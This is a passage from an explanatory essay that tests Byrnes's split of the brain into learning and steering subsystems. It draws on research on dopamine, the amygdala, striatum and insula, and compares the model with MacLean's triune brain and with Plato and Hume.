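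Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns directly which action to take. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns a policy may end up always choosing the third, so its tendencies to choose the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves as well as possible, but nobody could tell from those numbers that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

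One cited experiment fits this idea well. People learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. If they had valued all the options on a common scale, they should have preferred the one that sometimes brought a reward. But they had got used to avoiding the worse rewarding option and choosing the better punishing one, and they apparently carried those habits into the new choice.

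This argument still allows the brain to learn from a single signal. In the type of system that Hayden and Niv describe in most detail, one part learns how good each situation is and produces a reward-prediction error, which trains the choice of actions. They acknowledge that adding up different kinds of reward requires a common scale. A brain could therefore learn from one combined reward without storing a value for an apple. For Byrnes, the more serious part of their case is that people's choices depend heavily on the alternatives, because this suggests that the brain's final signal, whatever it is, may not rank outcomes consistently.

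### Several kinds of dopamine signal

If the brain had only one reward signal, dopamine would be the natural candidate. Liu and colleagues found that dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when isolated mice met their companions again. A drug that kept dopamine active there for longer made the mice seek even more contact. Both results fit the common view of dopamine as a reward signal.

But the team also discusses previous work that links the activity of dopamine cells in another part of the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, to the unpleasantness of being alone. The songbirds described earlier have dopamine cells that respond to errors in their singing. Dopamine can therefore signal different things depending on where it is released, and no single measurement of it can show how well an animal is doing overall.

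That is less of a problem for Byrnes than for anyone who equates dopamine with *the* reward, because he thinks the brain has several reinforcement learning systems. He reserves the word valence for the main one, which weighs very different things, such as pain and social status, against each other. A bird's song circuit could have its own error signal without affecting how the bird chooses between singing and eating. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the claim of a single signal harder to test, because Byrnes can assign any second signal that guides learning to a different system. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to find the signal that determines choices between unrelated needs and show that changing it shifts all such choices in the way he expects.

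### When one signal is not one goal

Suppose that Byrnes is right and a single valence does settle every choice. It still might not rank outcomes in a consistent order. He gives the example of a person who wins a prize and can choose between these sets of plates:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates that are just OK

Some people would choose B over A, because B is the same five plates with ten spares. They might choose C over B, because B looks like a set full of chips and cracks. They would of course choose A over C. These preferences are circular, since they go from A to B to C and back to A. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, but he bases it on similar ones. A reader objected that B is plainly better than C, since one could throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of splitting the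 set unless something drew their attention to it.

No fixed values can produce this pattern, because B would have to be worth more than A, A more than C, and C more than B. A single signal can produce it if its weights change with the comparison. Suppose the average quality of the plates is 9 in A, 4 in B and 6 in C. When someone compares A with B, the extra plates stand out. If number then has a weight of 1 and quality a weight of 0.1, B scores 15.4 and A scores 5.9. In the other two comparisons, quality stands out and the weights swap, so C beats B by 6.5 to 5.5, and A beats C by 9.5 to 6.5. The person chooses the higher total each time but has no overall favourite.

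Byrnes expects people who notice such a circle to try to resolve it, because they also want their preferences to stop working against one another. If so, people partly achieve a consistent goal through thought, rather than getting one from the Steering Subsystem at the start.

Whether shifting weights prevent the brain from having an objective depends on what shifts them. Hunger changes how much food is worth, but in Keramati and Gutkin's theory it does so by a fixed rule, so the animal still has one objective. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the strength of innate drives for much longer. These effects are better described as changes to the objective itself. They are compatible with a goal module, since the module's content can change while the module remains a separate part.

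The thirst experiment resembles a goal slot in a limited way. When light activated its thirst neurons, a hungry mouse could immediately use what it already knew about the water spout. But the switch happened only some of the time, and thirst is a need mice already have. Nothing in the experiment suggests that researchers could insert an arbitrary goal this way.

The plates example differs because the weights there change with how the person thinks about the options. A collection of innate drives can still count as a goal module, because it helps set what an animal learns to pursue and the definition doesn't require a consistent ranking. But the simplest picture of a mind needs a fixed ranking of outcomes that could be attached to any world model, and the drives don't supply one. In Byrnes's model, valence applies to thoughts made of learned concepts, so two people with identical drives could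 rank the same plates differently if one sees a chipped set of fifteen and the other sees five good plates and ten to throw away.

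## Where the amygdala, ventral striatum and insula belong

Popular accounts of the brain place fear in the amygdala, pleasure in the ventral (lower) part of the striatum, and disgust and gut feelings in the insula. Some scientific reviews assign functions in a similar way. *Understanding Emotions* (2021), for example, groups the amygdala with the hypothalamus as a controller of instincts such as hunger, fear and aggression. Byrnes puts the hypothalamus in his Steering Subsystem, but puts most of the amygdala, and all of the ventral striatum and insula, in the Learning Subsystem.

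He says these regions start out useless. If so, they have to learn what deserves fear or pleasure, using signals that originate elsewhere. If he is wrong, they contain some of the innate machinery for caring.

### Four tests for a region

The simplest way to classify a region is by its embryonic origin and cell types. Tissue that grows out of the embryonic cortex and has the cortex's cell types probably functions like the rest of the cortex. This is only a hint, since related tissues can have different functions.

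A better test is whether the region is useful before the animal has learned anything, because that is how Byrnes defines the two subsystems. Many of the relevant experiments use **optogenetics**, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off through an optical fibre. The results are easy to over-interpret, because stimulating a region can produce a behaviour even if the region still has to learn when to produce it. Similarly, a fire alarm whose sensor had to learn what smoke is would still sound on its first day if someone pressed the test button.

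Byrnes's Thought Assessors, the learned predictors of bodily reactions, would behave the same way, because genes fix their outputs and experience sets their inputs. So if switching on some cells makes a mouse freeze, the cells' outputs may be innate, but their inputs could still be learned. For the region to be useful before learning, the right sights, smells or tastes must also activate those cells in an animal that has never encountered them.

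A region that learns needs something to correct it, so one test is to look for signals from the hypothalamus or brainstem that reach the region after the event it should have predicted. Another is to see what changes when an animal or person loses the region. If the region was the source of an innate reaction, the reaction should disappear, but if it was a learned predictor of that reaction, the reaction should survive and no longer come before the event.

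### The amygdala

In *What is the amygdala?* (1998), the anatomists Larry Swanson and Gorica Petrovich argued that the amygdala is not one structure. On their account, the basolateral part is an offshoot of the cortex, the central part is a specialized piece of striatum that helps control automatic functions such as heart rate, and most of the rest belongs to the areas of cortex and striatum that deal with smell.

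Byrnes used Swanson's scheme in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). He has since marked the post as containing important errors, but he still defends its general picture. Circuits throughout this part of the brain run from a cortex-like region to a striatum-like one, then to a pallidum-like one, and back to the cortex through the thalamus. In the amygdala's loop, the basolateral part takes the place of the cortex and the central part takes the place of the striatum. Byrnes thinks the cortex and striatum learn from scratch, so he expects these parts of the amygdala to do so too.

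In the mouse brain atlas by Yao and colleagues, neurons from parts of the amygdala fall into the same broad group of cell types as neurons from the hypothalamus. This suggests that some of the amygdala may belong to the steering subsystem rather than the learning subsystem.

In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (2020), Byrnes explains what he thinks the amygdala learns. Reinforcement learning provides feedback only on how well the learner did, whereas supervised learning specifies what it should have done. For example, someone hit in the face by a ball should have flinched, and an innate circuit can easily determine that after the impact. By then it is too late to flinch, so the brain needs another circuit that can pick up the warning signs.

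A simple circuit of this kind would compare how often each signal is active shortly before the correction with how often it is active in general. Suppose a neuron that responds to the words "Did you see the news?" is active 1% of the time overall, but 40% of the time just before a burst of stress hormone. The ratio is 40, so the circuit strengthens that connection, and eventually the words alone make the heart beat faster. A neuron that is active half the time whether or not stress follows has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't help predict stress.

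Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why a horror film becomes less frightening each time someone watches it. The amygdala learns that nothing bad follows these scenes, so a viewer who still wants the thrill has to find a new film.

There is some evidence for the corrections themselves. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021), Byrnes proposes that dopamine carries them to parts of the amygdala. Flies have a system that could work this way. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. *Olfactory instruction for fear* (Canteras, Pavesi and Carobrez, 2015) reviews research on how rodents react to the smell of cats. One site in the hypothalamus and one in the midbrain strongly influence this innate fear. Researchers can teach an animal to fear a new smell by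 chemically stimulating these sites instead of exposing it to a real threat. This is what one would expect if the Steering Subsystem trains the amygdala, although the signals could be training other regions as well.

### A patient without an amygdala

A woman researchers call S.M. has a rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, which destroyed her amygdala on both sides. According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013), people with amygdala damage tend not to startle more easily in a threatening situation, not to learn to react to a cue that comes before something unpleasant, and not to sweat in anticipation of trouble.

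In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients with the same kind of damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can make people feel they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* (2016) notes that people with this damage panic more often than others in tests like this, and suggests that a healthy amygdala may help hold panic back.

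These patients lost the anticipation but kept the reaction, as Byrnes's model predicts. A brainstem circuit can detect carbon dioxide directly, so it does not need a learned prediction. The evidence is not entirely clear, however, because the amygdala also seems to contain an innate sensor for at least one threat, even though people can panic without it. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* (2023) reports that neurons in the basolateral amygdala can detect carbon dioxide, about a tenth as sensitively as the main brainstem detector, and that stimulating them with the gas produces signs of fear.

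S.M.'s reaction to snakes is harder to explain. Feinstein and colleagues had taken her to a pet shop a few years earlier, where she handled a snake with curiosity and no sign of fear. Byrnes thinks people have an innate snake detector in the brainstem, and it should still work without an amygdala, as the carbon dioxide detector does. Perhaps it only draws a person's attention to snakes, and most of the fear is learned. Or perhaps innate fear of things outside the body does depend on the amygdala.

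### Innate reactions to smells

Research on mice supports the second possibility, at least for smell. Mice freeze at the smell of trimethylthiazoline, a chemical in fox odour, without having to learn that it is dangerous. The olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, sends fibres to a part of the amygdala called the cortical amygdala. *The smell of fear* (2015) describes a 2014 study in which Cory Root and colleagues used light to silence this connection. The mice then froze less and avoided the smell less. When the team switched on cells at the front of the cortical amygdala, the mice behaved as if they had smelled a fox.

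Switching on the cells shows only that they can trigger a reaction, but silencing the input shows that an odour the mice had not learned to fear was reaching the cortical amygdala and helping to trigger the right reaction. Both the inputs and the outputs therefore seem to be innate.

The anatomy suggests how genes could arrange this. Each type of smell receptor sends its signals to a fixed spot in the olfactory bulb. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* (2021) explains that the connections from the bulb to the cortical amygdala preserve some of this layout, while those to the piriform cortex, a larger smell area nearby, do not. Byrnes's argument that genes cannot specify which cortical neurons will respond to hawks does not apply to an odour whose signals always arrive in the same place.

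In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that switching on cells at the front of the cortical amygdala made mice avoid a place, while switching on cells at the back attracted them to it. The front connects mainly to the medial amygdala, and the back mainly to the nucleus accumbens in the ventral striatum.

The team also recorded from 345 neurons in 13 mice as they smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. The neurons' combined activity showed which odour was present but not whether it was attractive or aversive. A computer program that identified the odours from this activity was no more likely to confuse two odours of the same kind than two of different kinds, such as fox odour and peanut oil. Similar proportions of neurons in the front and back of the region responded to each odour.

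Howe and colleagues conclude that the cortical amygdala identifies odours and that the regions it connects to give them their value. But if its front and back respond alike to the smell of a fox, it is unclear why the mouse runs away. Part of the explanation may be that the recordings missed the activity that guides avoidance in freely moving mice. The researchers had to hold the mice's heads still, and under those conditions the mice did not reliably react differently to good and bad odours.

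Learned fear of a smell can use a different route from innate fear. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* (2022) describes mice that lacked the upper part of the olfactory bulb's map. They did not fear fox odour until researchers paired it with an injection that made them ill. The amygdala is similarly divided. According to *Olfactory Evaluation in Alzheimer's Disease Model Mice* (2022), its medial part has a key role in innate fear and in sexual preferences based on smell, while its basolateral part is essential for learning that an odour predicts something good or bad.

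The basolateral amygdala fits Byrnes's model fairly well, but the cortical and medial parts seem to contain innate circuits that affect what a mouse wants and fears.

### Hunting and the central amygdala

Wenfei Han and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could make mice hunt by switching on neurons in the central amygdala. The mice chased and bit live crickets, but also attacked sticks and bottle caps. Fibres running to the midbrain controlled the chase, and fibres running to the lower brainstem controlled the bite.

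Stimulating these fibres can trigger hunting because they lead to brainstem circuits that can produce the movements, so the result does not require an innate hunting program in the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes expects the central amygdala to have many small groups of cells with fixed connections of this kind. The experiment does not show how those cells come to respond to prey. It would count against his model if mice needed the central amygdala to attack the first cricket they ever saw.

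### The ventral striatum

The ventral striatum is easier to place because it develops with the rest of the striatum and is full of the same medium spiny neurons. Byrnes thinks most of the striatum estimates valence, and that a smaller part, including the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens, predicts particular bodily reactions.

Its training signal is also the best known. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* describes how the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light preceded the juice, the light produced the burst and the juice had no effect. If no juice followed the light, activity dropped below its normal level when the juice was due.

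This pattern closely matches the reward-prediction error, though not perfectly. As the monkeys learned, the response to the light grew faster than the response to the juice faded, whereas in the standard theory the two should change together.

Losing dopamine has the effect one would expect if the striatum holds learned estimates. Animals without dopamine in the forebrain lose the motivation to look for food and eventually starve, but they keep their innate reaction to it and still eat if somebody puts it in their mouths.

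The main evidence on the other side comes from Kent Berridge's research group, which found a region of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens of rats that it calls a **hedonic hotspot**. When the group injected an opioid drug there, the rats responded to sugar with more than twice as many of the licking movements that indicate pleasure. Pleasure in sweetness is presumably innate, so if the hotspot generates it, part of the reward function is in the striatum.

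But rats do not seem to need the hotspot to enjoy sugar. In 2014, Chao-Yi Ho and Berridge damaged or temporarily silenced small areas of rats' brains and watched how the rats reacted to sugar. Damaging the nucleus accumbens never made them react with disgust, though silencing part of it did. Either damaging or silencing the back of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, made sugar disgusting to them. The nucleus accumbens can therefore strongly influence a rat's pleasure in sugar, but the reaction itself seems to depend more on the pallidum and the brainstem.

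### The insula

The insula is cortex by origin and structure. On Byrnes's account, it should learn about the body by predicting the next signals from the heart, gut and tongue, much as the visual cortex learns about scenes. An animal that loses its insula should lose some of what it knows about its body but keep its innate reactions.

This is roughly what happens with taste. Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015) note in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* that animals still accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones after surgeons have disconnected the upper brain from the brainstem. To test what the insula adds, the team trained thirsty mice to lick after one taste and hold back after another, until the mice were right almost 90% of the time. When the team used a drug to silence the part of the insula that responds to bitter, the mice could no longer reliably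 identify bitter tastes, but they still recognized sweet ones. Silencing the sweet area had the opposite effect. The mice recovered as the drug wore off.

Damage to the insula can also remove a learned desire. Nasir Naqvi and colleagues reported in 2007 that smokers with insula damage were much more likely than smokers with other brain damage to quit easily and without cravings. Nobody is born with a drive for cigarettes, so the finding fits the idea that the insula holds learned knowledge of how smoking feels.

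Experiments that stimulate the insula pose a problem for Byrnes. In mice, its sweet and bitter areas are about 2 mm apart. When Peng and colleagues stimulated the sweet area, mice that were no longer very thirsty licked eagerly at plain water. When they stimulated the bitter area, thirsty mice stopped drinking. Strong stimulation made some of them gag and try to clean their mouths, although the water was plain. Mice also came to prefer a chamber where their sweet area was stimulated and to avoid one where their bitter area was stimulated.

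Ordinary mice have tasted sweet and bitter food, so they could have learned these reactions. To test this, the team repeated the licking test with mice that lacked a gene called TRPM5 and so had never tasted either. They stimulated the bitter area in nine of these mice and the sweet area in ten, and the mice reacted as ordinary mice had.

This is a more serious problem for Byrnes's view than the edge detectors in kittens with no visual experience, because here a patch of cortex appears to be innately connected to approach or avoidance.

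Even so, the experiment with inexperienced mice tested only the outputs. The mice could not taste sweet or bitter, so the experiment could not show whether those tastes would reach the right areas without learning. *Top-Down Control of Sweet and Bitter Taste in the Mammalian Brain* (Jin, Fishman and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the missing evidence. It reports that genetically distinct neurons in the brainstem carry sweet and bitter signals to the cortex, so genes could plausibly give each taste its own route. Together, the two studies make it likely that the path from the tongue through the insula to the reaction is largely innate.

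Byrnes could reply that these brainstem neurons may fire spontaneously and train the insula before the animal tastes anything, as retinal waves may train the visual cortex. That would preserve the claim that the insula learns from scratch, but the mouse would still inherit the preference.

Researchers also disagree about whether sweet and bitter tastes have separate areas in the brain. *Mapping Fos-immunoreactive neurons activated by intra-oral infusion of quinine, sucrose or water* (2026) used a marker of recent neural activity and found that taste cortex and several parts of the amygdala responded similarly to sugar and to bitter quinine. This finding is hard to reconcile with separate areas, although results from this marker do not always match direct recordings.

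### Identity in the insula, value in the amygdala

Another experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that activity in the insula represents the taste itself, not just whether it is good. They trained mice to lick after tasting something bitter or weakly salty, and to hold back after tasting something sweet. Mice like both sweet and weakly salty tastes. When the trained mice tasted weak salt while the sweet area was switched on, they held back. The same stimulation makes untrained mice lick, but the trained mice apparently treated it as sweetness and followed the rule they had learned.

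The value of a taste seems to depend on the amygdala. Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, found that the sweet and bitter areas connect to different parts of the amygdala. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (2021) identifies these as the basolateral part for sweet and the central part for bitter. The Zuker Lab at Columbia University, which did this research, reports that mice with a silenced amygdala no longer behaved as if sweet was good and bitter was bad, but could still tell the two apart. A mouse has to learn a different response to each taste to show that it can distinguish them, so this result is about mice that had already experienced both.

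In these mice, knowing what a taste is can be separated from caring about it. But the insula and the parts of the amygdala involved are all in Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, so the separation is within that subsystem, not between it and the Steering Subsystem.

The insula is also only one of several routes by which taste affects behaviour. In rodents, taste signals travel from the brainstem to the amygdala and the hypothalamus without passing through the insula, according to *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* (2017). *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception* (2021) reports that stimulating certain taste neurons in the brainstem makes mice lick more for water and for saccharin. Jin and colleagues found that feedback from the bitter area of the insula to the brainstem strengthens incoming bitter signals there and weakens sweet ones. For taste, then,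 the two subsystems form a loop, and both contain parts that seem to be innate.

### Three versions of the line

Byrnes, Marblestone, and Chen and Macosko agree about the hypothalamus, the brainstem and most of the cortex, but treat the regions in between differently.

Byrnes classifies a region by whether it learns from scratch, using embryonic origin as a guide. The pallidum forms an embryonic layer separate from the cortex and the striatum. He now thinks that some of it is basically an extension of a brainstem system that controls arousal, which puts that part in the steering subsystem. How to classify the rest depends on where one decides that the learning algorithm ends. In his 2021 sketch, the pallidum strengthens proposals to which the striatum assigns a high value and weakens the others. A circuit that does only that could count either as the last step of the learning algorithm or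 as a fixed device that acts on the algorithm's results.

Chen and Macosko sort regions by their cell types, so they put the whole pallidum on the steering side. They never discuss the amygdala or the insula by name, but in one chart they class the "cortical subplate" as a learning centre, and the standard mouse atlas includes the basolateral amygdala in that region. They also treat the nucleus accumbens as part of the learning side when they discuss how drugs that act there can reduce cravings.

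Marblestone's version in Asterisk is looser. He says the Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, "with contributions from other regions like the pallidum". He does not place the amygdala or insula separately, but he follows Byrnes in expecting most Thought Assessors to be in the extended striatum, which Byrnes defines as including part of the amygdala.

Ho and Berridge found that damage to the ventral pallidum makes sugar disgusting, which is a good reason to put at least that part on the steering side. Tanaka and Tanabe (2026), in *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, found that bitter tastes also activate cells in the same area, so it is not simply a pleasure centre.

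### How many exceptions the model can absorb

Byrnes expects some minor exceptions. He mentions the olfactory bulb, which develops from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but may work more like the thalamus. He also would not be surprised if a small cluster of cells on the learning side produced useful behaviour without learning it first. The cortical and medial amygdala and the taste areas of the insula are good candidates.

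Whether the line between the two subsystems remains informative depends less on the number of exceptions than on whether they follow a rule that somebody could have stated in advance. The candidate exceptions here all respond to chemicals, and the signals for smell and taste seem to arrive at places that genes can specify. If innate preferences in the cortex and amygdala turn up only in cases like these, one amendment can cover all of them. The model would still make the risky prediction that no part of the cortex has an innate preference about anything the brain must first learn to recognize, such as a friend or a debt.

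An innate attraction to faces that depended on the visual cortex would be much harder to reconcile with Byrnes's division. He could still reclassify that patch of cortex as part of the Steering Subsystem, but if he did this with every exception, the two names would mean only "parts that learn" and "parts that don't", and a region's location would no longer help predict what it does.

The exceptions are still a problem for the amended version. They take up very little of the brain, but they all concern what is good or bad for the animal, so they matter more to the question of where caring is located than their size suggests. They also weaken Byrnes's argument that each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses, because some innate reactions to smells and tastes seem to use the Learning Subsystem's pathways.

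The table applies the four tests to each region.

| Region | Origin and cells | Useful before learning? | Training signals | Effect of loss | Likely side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Cortex-like | Can detect carbon dioxide; little other evidence | Probably dopamine and innate fear circuits | Trouble learning what odours predict | Learning |
| Central amygdala | Striatum-like | Outputs probably; inputs unknown | Probably dopamine | Trouble learning to avoid odours | Learning |
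| Cortical and medial amygdala | Cortex-like and striatum-like | Yes, for some odours | Unclear | Weaker innate reactions to odours | Mixed |
| Ventral striatum | Striatum | No clear evidence | Dopamine, as a reward-prediction error | Sugar still pleasant; without dopamine, no search for food | Learning |
| Insula | Cortex | Probably, for sweet and bitter | The body's next signals, in Byrnes's model | Tastes hard to identify; innate reactions remain | Learning, with an exception for taste |
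| Pallidum | Separate embryonic layer; many cell types | Probably, in parts | Unclear | Sugar becomes disgusting after damage to the rear ventral part | Mostly steering |

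## The triune brain and reason against passion

The popular idea that a "lizard brain" produces our urges underneath a newer brain that thinks comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. Specialists in brain evolution rejected it decades ago. Byrnes calls it rubbish, but admits that his Steering Subsystem looks suspiciously like MacLean's reptilian brain. If the resemblance is more than superficial, the evidence against MacLean's theory may also count against Byrnes's.

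### MacLean's three brains

MacLean first set out his theory in 1959 and later named it the **triune brain**. He thought evolution had built the brain in three layers. The oldest, inherited from reptiles, consists of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum and pallidum. It handles instincts such as defending a territory. Early mammals added the limbic system, which includes the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus. This layer brought emotion and care for the young. Later mammals added the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, which MacLean connected with language and reason.

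MacLean thought each layer of the brain had a good deal of independence. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of the layers as three connected "biological computers", each with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity" and its own memory.

According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean speak in 1971 and later spread the theory through *The Dragons of Eden*, which won a Pulitzer Prize. The article also describes a survey of 20 introductory psychology textbooks. Most discussed brain evolution, and almost all of those repeated the lizard-brain story.

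MacLean did have some evidence. When he removed part of the "reptilian" brain from a male monkey, the monkey stopped making aggressive gestures at its own reflection, which it had mistaken for a rival. This shows that the gestures depend on that tissue, but not that the tissue dates from reptiles or has its own mind.

### Why biologists reject the layers

Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reports that lampreys have the same basal ganglia circuits as mammals, in every detail researchers have studied so far. They also have a pallium, the structure that became the cortex in mammals. One part of it contains a map of the visual field, another has maps of the body, and a third produces a wide range of movements when researchers stimulate it. The wiring and chemistry of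 these areas suggest that lampreys and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor, though they could have evolved separately.

Cisek concludes that almost all the basic pieces of a mammal's brain existed half a billion years ago. The first members of the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals appeared only about 312 million years ago, according to *The Brains of Reptiles and Birds* (Güntürkün, Stacho and Ströckens, 2017). So the structures that MacLean credited to mammals had forerunners nearly 200 million years before there were any reptiles.

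Later changes were mostly in proportion. Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a very long snout rather than a new organ on top of an old one. Cisek suggests one reason the cortex could grow so much in mammals. Fibres from the thalamus enter it at right angles to its surface, which divides it into columns, and evolution could add more columns without much extra wiring. In reptiles and birds, the fibres enter the pallium along its surface. This fits Chen and Macosko's idea that learning regions grow by repeating the same parts.

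MacLean's layers do not match how the brain develops either. The cortex, the striatum and part of the hypothalamus all grow out of the same segment of the embryonic brain, but MacLean put them in three different layers.

MacLean's division of functions also fails. The hippocampus belongs to his emotional layer, but it mainly supports memory. Emotional reactions involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the amygdala. Even the brainstem has changed during evolution, since *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) describes clusters of cells there that other species seem to lack. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen made the general case against MacLean in their 2020 article *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*.

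*Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (2012) gives a kinder reading of MacLean, stressing that his three brains cooperate and are not simply stacked. This answers the complaint that he treated them as too separate, but not the objections to his account of how they evolved.

### What brain size can show

The telencephalon makes up 22% of the brain in frogs and 87% in humans, which suggests that it expanded rather than first appearing in mammals. These percentages alone are not enough to refute MacLean, because the telencephalon includes the striatum, which he thought reptiles had. The detailed anatomy of lampreys is better evidence.

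A part of the brain can also grow while its percentage share shrinks. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so suppose their volumes are 300 and 100. The telencephalon takes up 87% of the human brain and 79% of the chimpanzee's, or volumes of 261 and 79. That leaves 39 and 21 for the rest of the brain, which has nearly doubled even though its share has fallen from 21% to 13%. Much of the rest is cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as part of the Learning Subsystem.

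Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. Güntürkün and colleagues point out that whale brains weigh up to 9 kg, compared with about 1.45 kg for a human's. Dividing by body weight does not help much, because pygmy shrew and human brains both make up about 2.1% of body weight. A raven's brain weighs only 14 g, yet members of the crow and parrot families do as well as nonhuman primates in tests of tool use and planning.

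The number of neurons seems a better guide. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (2024) reports that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Some have as many neurons in the pallium as some primates. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), which covers 251 species, found that birds and mammals independently evolved larger brains and more neurons.

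These findings support Byrnes's view that flexible intelligence needs a large Learning Subsystem, as long as "large" refers to the number of neurons rather than volume. They fit poorly with MacLean's account, because crows do all this without a six-layered neocortex.

### What the two-part model keeps

Byrnes did not simply merge two of MacLean's layers. The table shows where each of them puts the main structures.

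| Structure | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Amygdala | Limbic | Mostly Learning |
| Neocortex | Neomammalian | Learning |

Byrnes's division splits both the reptilian and the limbic layers. He moves the striatum to the same side as the cortex, which also brings the division closer to how the brain develops, though the hypothalamus remains an exception.

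He keeps MacLean's idea that some parts of the brain supply innate drives and reactions while others make flexible behaviour possible. He drops the evolutionary sequence, the three separate minds, and the ranking of motives, in which base urges come from low in the brain and noble ones from the top. Chen and Macosko agree, and count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives of the Steering Subsystem.

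Fruit flies have both kinds of subsystem, which is a good reason not to call either one old or new. Byrnes thinks their learning centre, the mushroom body, may share an origin with the cortex in an ancestor that lived about 700 million years ago. If so, the division is older than vertebrates. If the two structures evolved separately, a similar division evolved twice, which would be stronger evidence that it is useful.

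The common origin is uncertain, and Cisek's history makes it harder to accept. He thinks the brain of the earliest chordates, the group that later gave rise to vertebrates, consisted mainly of a simple hypothalamus and a hindbrain that controlled swimming. In his account, the telencephalon expanded later from a region of the hypothalamus that processed smells. If an earlier ancestor had a learning centre, that smell region must have contained some remnant of it. If there was no such remnant, the innate parts did come first in our lineage, although long before reptiles.

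Resemblance to MacLean's discredited theory is not a fair objection to Byrnes's model. MacLean was wrong about when the parts of the brain appeared and how they fit together, and Byrnes does not repeat those claims. Byrnes's central claim, that the cortex and striatum learn from scratch, has to be judged on other evidence.

The resemblance is still a good reason for caution. MacLean's critics complained that he looked for evidence to support his theory instead of trying to disprove it, and a similar worry applies to how Byrnes judges his own model. The triune brain also lasted because it seemed to confirm people's existing belief that a rational self struggles to control an animal one. Readers can easily take Byrnes's model as support for the same belief, although he rejects it.

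### Plato's charioteer and Hume's slave

That belief is much older than neuroscience. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a charioteer with two winged horses. One horse loves honour and obeys commands, while the other is unruly and barely responds to the whip. *Carl Sagan's Dragons* (Modern Occultist News, 2026) describes how Sagan applied this image to MacLean's theory, with the neocortex as the charioteer and the two lower layers as the horses.

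The comparison with Plato suits MacLean better than it suits Byrnes. Plato's charioteer steers, but he also has his own desire to see the truth. In the *Republic*, each of the three parts of the soul has its own desires and pleasures. Each part is therefore something like a small person who both knows and wants things, and so is each of MacLean's "biological computers".

By contrast, David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that people can use reason to discover facts and work out the effects of an action, but reason cannot make them want those effects. For example, a man may work out that a road leads to the harbour, but he will take it only if he wants to reach the harbour or something beyond it.

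Reason can still change what people want. In one of Hume's examples, someone longs for a fruit because they think it tastes excellent, and stops longing for it when they learn that it does not. They no longer expect the fruit to satisfy their more basic desire for something that tastes good.

Hume also explained why people think they feel reason fighting passion. Some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that people easily mistake them for reason. When a calm passion overcomes a violent one, people therefore think reason has won.

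Hume held that beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe later illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. But if the basket contains margarine and the shopper's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the basket, whereas if the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers usually compare a belief to the detective's list, because it should fit the world, and a desire to the shopper's, because it leads a person to make the world fit it.

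None of this requires beliefs and desires to be in different places. Both lists could be on the same sheet of paper, and one would still be a shopping list because of how the shopper uses it. Similarly, a single patch of cortex could contribute to both a belief and a desire. Hume could therefore be right about the mind even if every region of the brain did both jobs, and finding separate regions for the two would not prove him right. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's separate argument that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be, but that argument is about reasoning, not about where anything is located in the brain.

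### The hunger striker

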